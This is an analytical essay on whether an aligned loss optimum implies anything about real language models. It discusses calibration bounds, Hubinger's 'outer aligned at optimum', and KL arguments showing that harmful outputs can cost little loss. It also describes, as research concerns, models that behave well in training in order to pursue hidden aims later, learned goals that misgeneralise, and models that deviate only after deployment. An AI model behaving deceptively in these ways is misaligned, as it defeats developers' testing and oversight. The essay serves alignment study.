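A similar argument explains why models can be well calibrated while making many errors. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by 0.023 nats per question. If training has left no easy improvements of this kind, the model must be calibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, make this exact for yes-or-no predictions. They consider adjustments that depend only on the model's stated probability and change gradually with it. Let G be the largest reduction in loss that any such adjustment achieves. Let C be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average gap between outcomes and predictions under any weighting that also changes gradually with the prediction. For cross-entropy, with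 both the adjustments and the weights defined on the log-odds,

2C² ≤ G ≤ 4C.

If no adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, C is at most 0.01. This bound does not depend on how far the model is from the prediction optimum. For example, a model that assigns each date a probability equal to its overall frequency as a birthday can be perfectly calibrated and still almost never name the right date.

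A model can have the lowest loss in a restricted class and still give wrong probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which here uses an S-shaped curve to predict the probability of a "yes" from a single number x. Their example has equal numbers of "no" cases, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and "yes" cases, spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two overlap, the true probability of a "yes" is always 50%, but the best curve rises from about 19% to 81%. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce that shape.

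A deep network can represent many such corrections by adding a layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that training would already have made any large improvement of this kind, or developers would have found it by trying larger networks. They prove a version of this for a method that minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. It remains a conjecture that a similar result holds for ordinary training.

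The relevant loss is the loss on new text, not on the training data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly and were often badly calibrated on new images. A language model that sees most of its data only once has less opportunity to overfit in this way.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from single predictions to the meaning of whole answers. They prove that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence lowers the loss. To make such an adjustment, the model must change its first token according to the answer it is likely to reach. They prove that a small addition to the network can do this if the model can already predict, at each point, how likely it is to end up with its most common answer. To complete the argument, they assume that training finds adjustments that are easy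 to learn, an assumption with only partial theoretical support.

According to their theory, a model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers. They tested this on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training a small add-on to predict that distribution from the question alone. This task did not require identifying the correct answer. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. When a model reasons at length about a maths problem, its final answer is hard to predict from the question, which would explain why calibration fails there.

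Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This is good evidence that a model can be well calibrated without being near the optimum, though it covers only four sets of maths and factual questions.

### Common failures and feasible corrections

Both kinds of guarantee rely on the fact that correcting a failure would lower the loss, so they cover only failures common enough for the correction to lower it noticeably. If a model fails after one real beginning in a million, a test for that failure has an advantage of at most 0.000001. Ruling out such a test with Cao and Vempala's theorem would require a model about 10^20 times as large as ruling out one with an advantage of 0.1. If questions on which a model is 70% confident but 60% accurate come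 up once in a million tokens, fixing its confidence lowers the loss by only 0.00000002 nats per token.

The model must also be able to compute the correction while generating. When a document gives a hash followed by its text, a program can quickly check that the two match, but a limited model's documents almost always fail this check. This doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, because the theorem allows the model enough time to try every continuation. With a realistic amount of time per token, a model can fail a test that is quick to run and often relevant, even when training could find no way to improve the model.

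## Does "outer aligned at the optimum" say anything about a model that never reaches it?

The label "outer aligned at the optimum" describes a loss function, and we can infer little from it about a particular model trained on that loss. If the optimum is aligned, a model that reaches it cannot behave harmfully. But a model that falls short of the optimum can write harmful text in one document out of a hundred, and this raises its loss by less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's estimated excess loss.

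### Hubinger's definition

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed calling a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what we want. If L is the loss, the condition is

every function f that minimises L(f) is trying to do what we want.

One harmful minimiser disqualifies a loss, but a model that tries to help and makes mistakes still passes. The condition covers all functions from inputs to outputs, including those that no computer could calculate.

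Hubinger knew that no practical model reaches the minimum loss, but considered it because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it hard. A low loss may go along with good behaviour in today's models but not in stronger ones. If the lowest possible loss guarantees good behaviour, a model that reaches it must behave well, though Hubinger accepted that models could still behave badly as their loss falls towards that minimum.

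Later that year, Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) restated the condition in terms of models that perform optimally "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data". A footnote explains this as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. In the comments, a reader suggested that this should cover every point the model could encounter, since a model could otherwise pass by memorising a finite set. Hubinger declined, saying it is enough for the model to be optimal on every input it ever receives. Those inputs include whatever people type after training, so nobody can check the condition in advance.

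Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, applied the test to several ways of training AI. One of them, imitative amplification, trains a model to copy the answers of a person who can consult the model. With infinite data, model size and training time, the result would be an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The loss passes the test if that tree is aligned, and Hubinger thought people could probably arrange that.

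Two other proposals, microscope AI and STEM AI, probably fail the test. Microscope AI trains a predictor so that people can study what it has learned, and STEM AI trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. For microscope AI, Hubinger relied on Paul Christiano's argument about an idealised predictor that weighs every program that could have produced the data. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict accurately for a while to manipulate later predictions.

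But Hubinger did not reject either proposal. Christiano's argument is about an uncomputable limit, and feasible approximations "could still be completely fine". So even in this early use, a loss that failed the test could still produce a safe model.

### What counts as optimal prediction?

Finnveden (2021), in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, argued that prediction does better on this test than Hubinger had allowed. Imitating a person means predicting what that person would do and then doing it, so if prediction fails, imitation fails too. A model with the best possible loss on everything it encounters cannot manipulate anyone, because any change to a correct answer would raise its loss. Finnveden therefore treated the manipulative programs in Christiano's argument as a failure to reach the optimum rather than a flaw in the optimum. One exception is a predictor whose answers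 influence events, since it might lower its loss by making self-fulfilling prophecies.

The best possible loss is hard to define for a model like GPT-3, whose training text contains only a tiny fraction of the prompts people could type. One could extend the text using Christiano's idealised predictor, but this brings back the manipulative programs. One could instead ask how people would extend it, but the standard should still apply to models that far exceed human ability.

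Finnveden's preferred solution starts with all the ways history could have gone since some past date, weighted by their quantum probabilities. It keeps only those in which someone had trained GPT-3 on exactly the same data by 2020. The optimum is then the distribution of unseen text in these histories. Finnveden admits that this is contrived. It may also give odd results for some prompts. For example, a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, would fit only very strange histories.

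Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disliked the label for this reason. A model is optimal only relative to some distribution of data, and Shah thought choosing that distribution was especially hard. Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, objected that prediction is not a fully specified target, because even after choosing a loss, one needs a prior over possible data to define the expected loss. Demski considered using the data a model will actually meet as the standard instead. That makes "prediction is outer aligned" technically true, but training still has to produce a model that does well on data nobody has seen.

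These objections matter less for contexts that occur in the distribution the training text comes from, because the true next-token probabilities are defined there. For other contexts, the text alone does not determine an optimum. Suppose someone has settled those cases too, and the resulting optimum is aligned. What would that imply about a model that is still 0.16 to 0.25 nats per token away from it?

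### What an aligned optimum does imply

If the optimum is aligned, harmful behaviour in contexts that occur must eventually stop the loss from falling further. Some objectives lack this property. A model trained to maximise people's approval of its answers may at first gain approval by being accurate, but a sufficiently capable model might gain more by flattering or misleading people. Further training would then make the model worse. A predictor can't lower its loss on existing text in a comparable way, because the next token is already fixed.

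There is even a direct path from any model to the optimum. Let p be the true distribution of documents and q the model, and consider the mixture

(1 − t)q + tp.

As t rises from 0 to 1, the share of harmful documents changes linearly from the model's share to the optimum's. If the optimum produces none, the share falls in proportion to 1 − t. The excess loss falls by at least the same proportion, because the forward KL divergence is convex.

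Training usually cannot follow this path because it adjusts parameters rather than whole distributions, and a model with limited capacity cannot represent most of these mixtures. The model's loss can therefore fall while its behaviour gets worse. In the example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the model with the lower loss wrote 46 times as many wrong 100-word documents as the other model.

Developers can also use the label to compare objectives. Hubinger preferred imitation to approval largely because we know what perfect imitation of a person looks like. In the approval version of amplification, the limit is a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise approval, and Hubinger thought it would be very hard to guarantee anything about it. This is a reason to choose imitation if the two methods are otherwise equally good, but it does not show that a half-trained imitator is safer than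 a half-trained approval-seeker.

Finally, a model close enough to an aligned optimum must behave well most of the time. Divide all possible documents into harmful ones and the rest. Grouping outcomes in this way never increases a KL divergence. If the optimum never writes a harmful document and the model does so with probability b, the divergence between the two groupings is −ln(1 − b). With an excess loss of D nats per document, this gives

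b ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

At D = 0.01, at most 1% of the model's documents are harmful. The same formula applies to single tokens after real text. Chinchilla's corrected excess is 0.16 nats per token, so at most 15% of its next tokens can be of a kind that the optimum never produces. But the excess for a document of 1,000 tokens is 160 nats, and by the same formula all but one document in 10^69 could be harmful.

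### Where the optimum misleads

A model at the prediction optimum would reverse hashes and factor enormous numbers whenever that helped it predict, which no real model can do. This weakens the argument that a predictor has no room to manipulate anyone, because a limited model is wrong or unsure about many tokens and could behave in many different ways on them with the same loss.

The best feasible predictor may also work differently from the optimum, as the models trained on rule 54 apparently did. If a limited model matches a careful doctor's advice only in familiar cases, the optimum's alignment is no evidence about the model's advice in unfamiliar ones.

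The loss determines a model's predictions in every context that occurs, but only at the optimum. Above it, the same excess loss can come from small errors everywhere or from very large errors on a few tokens, so two models with equal losses can generate very different text.

The definition also excludes the failure that many alignment researchers fear most, a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. Such a model must eventually act badly on some input, so it does not have optimal loss on everything it encounters and is never optimal by Hubinger's definition. An aligned optimum is therefore no evidence that training will avoid producing such a model.

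### One bad document in a hundred

The bound on harmful documents is weak for long texts because the loss really does allow such models, and not because the proof is wasteful. Take any model q and any distribution m over documents, however harmful. Build a new model that writes a share ε of its documents as m would and the rest as q would:

q′ = (1 − ε)q + εm.

The probability that m gives to a document is never negative, so q′(x) is at least (1 − ε)q(x) for every document x. Taking logarithms gives

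−ln q′(x) ≤ −ln q(x) − ln(1 − ε).

This holds for every document, so the average loss over real text rises by at most −ln(1 − ε) nats per document. This is the same amount given earlier for impossible strings, but here m can contain any documents. The table compares this rise with Chinchilla's excess on a document of 1,000 tokens, using both estimates.

| Share of documents from m | Largest rise in loss per document | As a share of 250 nats | As a share of 160 nats |
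|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 nats | 0.004% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 0.105 nats | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 4.6 nats | 1.8% | 2.9% |

If q is the prediction optimum, even the model in the last row has a far lower loss than Chinchilla, although 99% of the documents it writes could be harmful.

The rise is so small because the new model gives only a small probability to a document being a bad one, and on real text that probability soon falls close to zero. At ε = 1%, its first-token probabilities are a weighted average, with 99% of the weight on q and 1% on m. If q gives each token of a real document twice the probability that m does, the weight on m falls to about 0.001% after ten tokens. The weight on m rises instead when the model generates text that happens to begin as m would. If m gives each of those tokens twice the probability that q does, the weight on m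 reaches 91% after ten tokens, and the model usually goes on to write a thoroughly bad document.

Scattered errors raise the loss much more. If a model had a separate 1% chance of producing an impossible token at each of 1,000 positions, the loss would rise by 10 nats per document instead of 0.01.

Bad behaviour after a rare prompt adds even less to the loss. Suppose a context occurs in one real document in a million, and the model then gives the real continuation a probability a billion times too low. This adds 20.7 nats to the loss on that document but only 0.00002 nats to the average. If the context never occurs in the training distribution, bad behaviour there adds nothing. But users choose their own prompts, so a context absent from the training text could still be common in use.

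Rare errors are tolerable when they fall at random and do little damage. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, points out that a very low error rate can still cause catastrophe if something selects when the errors occur. Averages over text do not distinguish between these cases.

### Does cheap bad behaviour have a reason to arise?

The calculation shows that a model could behave badly with almost no increase in loss, but not that training would produce such a model. The mixture has to store m and keep track of which kind of document it is writing, and both take capacity the model could use to predict real text better.

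Training also pushes against the mixture, though weakly. Suppose m contains only documents that never occur in real text, and one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of ε, controls m's share. Each real document pushes the parameter down by an amount proportional to ε. m's share keeps falling, but each halving takes twice as many documents as the one before. Bad behaviour of this kind would therefore fade unless something else sustained it.

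Limited capacity can make some bad behaviour persist, such as giving false birthdays for obscure people. But these are errors of knowledge, and a model can make them and still count as aligned under Hubinger's definition if it is trying to do what we want. We would need a different explanation for a model that pursues the wrong goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training, which searches for a model that performs well, may find one that itself searches for plans that best meet some goal. Training selects this goal only for its results on the training data. In the paper's example, a developer rewards an AI for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The AI may learn to look for doors or for red things, and the reward is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and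 other red objects, an AI that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find those objects instead of the doors.

Bad behaviour can arise here because the search that helps in training also causes the failure elsewhere. The maze example uses reinforcement learning, though, and Hubinger and colleagues don't suggest that all training leads to internal search. The goal of a learned search could also differ from the training objective on the training data itself, especially early in training.

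Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued that if the training objective is aligned, all remaining problems come from imperfect optimisation. If training produces a harmful model, either the model is optimal for the objective, in which case the objective was bad, or training failed to optimise fully. Here, an objective counts as aligned only if good performance in training guarantees good performance in use. After a debate about definitions, Wentworth restated the result with three separate conditions: an aligned objective, no errors of generalisation, and full optimisation. Language models do not meet either of the last two conditions.

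Demski gives two reasons to doubt that a preference for simple models would prevent harmful goals in text predictors. The argument that it would is that a harmful model seems to need everything a harmless one does, plus a goal, a way to plan and a sense of when to act, so training that favours simple models should favour the harmless one. Demski's first reason for doubt is that a good predictor of human writing already has to represent goals and plans, because the writers have them. The second is that it also has to represent much of the world, possibly including AI training. A short piece of added code might then be enough to turn a harmless model into a harmful one.

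Under a prior that halves a program's probability with each extra bit, 100 extra bits still make the altered program 2^100 times less likely than the original. The argument about added code therefore shows only that a general preference for short programs leaves little margin for ruling out harmful models, not that such models are likely. Nobody knows how closely neural network training follows such a preference. Some harmful model might also be shorter than every harmless one for an unrelated reason.

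Limiting a model's computation doesn't rule out harmful planning either. A lookup table needs an entry for every possible input, so beyond small tasks a clever algorithm is smaller and more practical. A model that had to be fast therefore wouldn't necessarily just look up its answers. Demski adds that a brain uses roughly the same amount of processing for each action, so a limit on computation per output doesn't exclude humanlike intelligence. A harmful calculation that is too long for one step could also be spread over many steps.

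Demski concludes that nobody has a convincing argument that such models will not appear, even when systems are trained only to predict. This is a weaker claim than predicting that they will appear. An aligned optimum does not supply the missing argument, which has to cover the models that training produces when it does not reach the optimum.

### What could replace the optimum?

For cross-entropy, the mixture calculation shows that the definition can't be fixed by requiring every nearly optimal model to be aligned as well. If "nearly optimal" allows an excess loss of 0.01 nats per document, it includes models that write harmful text 1% of the time. If it allows an excess as large as Chinchilla's, it includes models that almost always write harmful text. Any useful condition must therefore depend on more than the loss.

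One alternative is to ask whether the best-in-class model is aligned, which at least takes size and computation into account. The answer may differ from the one for the optimum. For example, the best model without memory produced "New Angeles", which the optimum would never do. The answer may also change with every increase in size. And training doesn't find the best-in-class model, so the condition still concerns a model that nobody has.

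Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made a similar change to the theory of rational action. The classical ideal is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value. If V(f, E) is the value of behaviour f in a set of environments E, the ideal is

f_opt = the f with the highest V(f, E), among all possible behaviours.

Calculating the best action takes time, so usually no program on a real machine M can behave this way. Russell and Subramanian therefore choose among programs:

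l_opt = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of these has the best expected results under tournament rules and is therefore bounded-optimal.

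Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of time pressure with three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. Running only the most accurate rule averages 0.21, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running only the middle rule averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better, so a designer who started from the most accurate rule would have chosen badly. They suspect, but do not prove, that designs aimed at perfect rationality are poor starting points for finding the best feasible program.

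For a language model, the machine corresponds to the architecture and the program to its parameters. If value means low loss, the bounded-optimal program is the best-in-class model. But in Russell and Subramanian's framework, value is whatever the designer wants from the agent's behaviour. If the designer needs real city names, the best feasible model in the earlier example writes "New York" every time, but cross-entropy selects the one that writes "New Angeles". An aligned optimum would make the lowest-loss model acceptable if computation were unlimited, but it does not limit how far the lowest-loss model and the most useful one differ on a real machine.

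Another option is to judge the whole training process. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* considers an AI that kidnaps people to do better at answering questions. One could blame the reward for not forbidding this, or the training process for producing a question-answerer that would consider it. The paper proposes deciding beforehand what each is responsible for. Hubinger later suggested a more complete account, called a training story, which describes how the desired model would work inside and explains why training would produce that model and not another.

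Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, recommends training stories over the usual approach, which is to find an objective that is safe to optimise without limit and then make an AI care about nothing else. Turner argues that finding such an objective may be harder than alignment itself, because a clever AI would search for mistakes in it. Turner also argues that making an AI care only about that objective is unnecessary, since people did not get their values by adopting one exact objective. Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. On this view, a loss should be judged by how each update changes the model, so a loss with a bad optimum might still produce a good model.

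Only part of this applies to a base model. The worry about exploiting mistakes has less force, because a base model is scored against text that people have already written, not by a judge it could deceive. The comparison with a chisel applies fully, because a base model is the result of a finite series of updates, not the minimiser of its loss. Turner cites Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who also thinks people should worry less about the extreme optima of objectives. But an equally general replacement for reasoning from the optimum would need a theory of which updates produce which behaviour, and researchers have only parts of one.

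In the meantime, developers can test the trained model by sampling from it. If 1% of its documents are harmful, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one, even though the harmful documents would raise the loss by no more than about 0.01 nats per document. For behaviour that appears in one document in a million, a 95% chance takes about three million samples. Sampling cannot reveal behaviour in contexts that no tester tries. It could also fail in the case Finnveden considers the central difficulty, where a model predicts well on training and test data and deviates only after people begin to use it.
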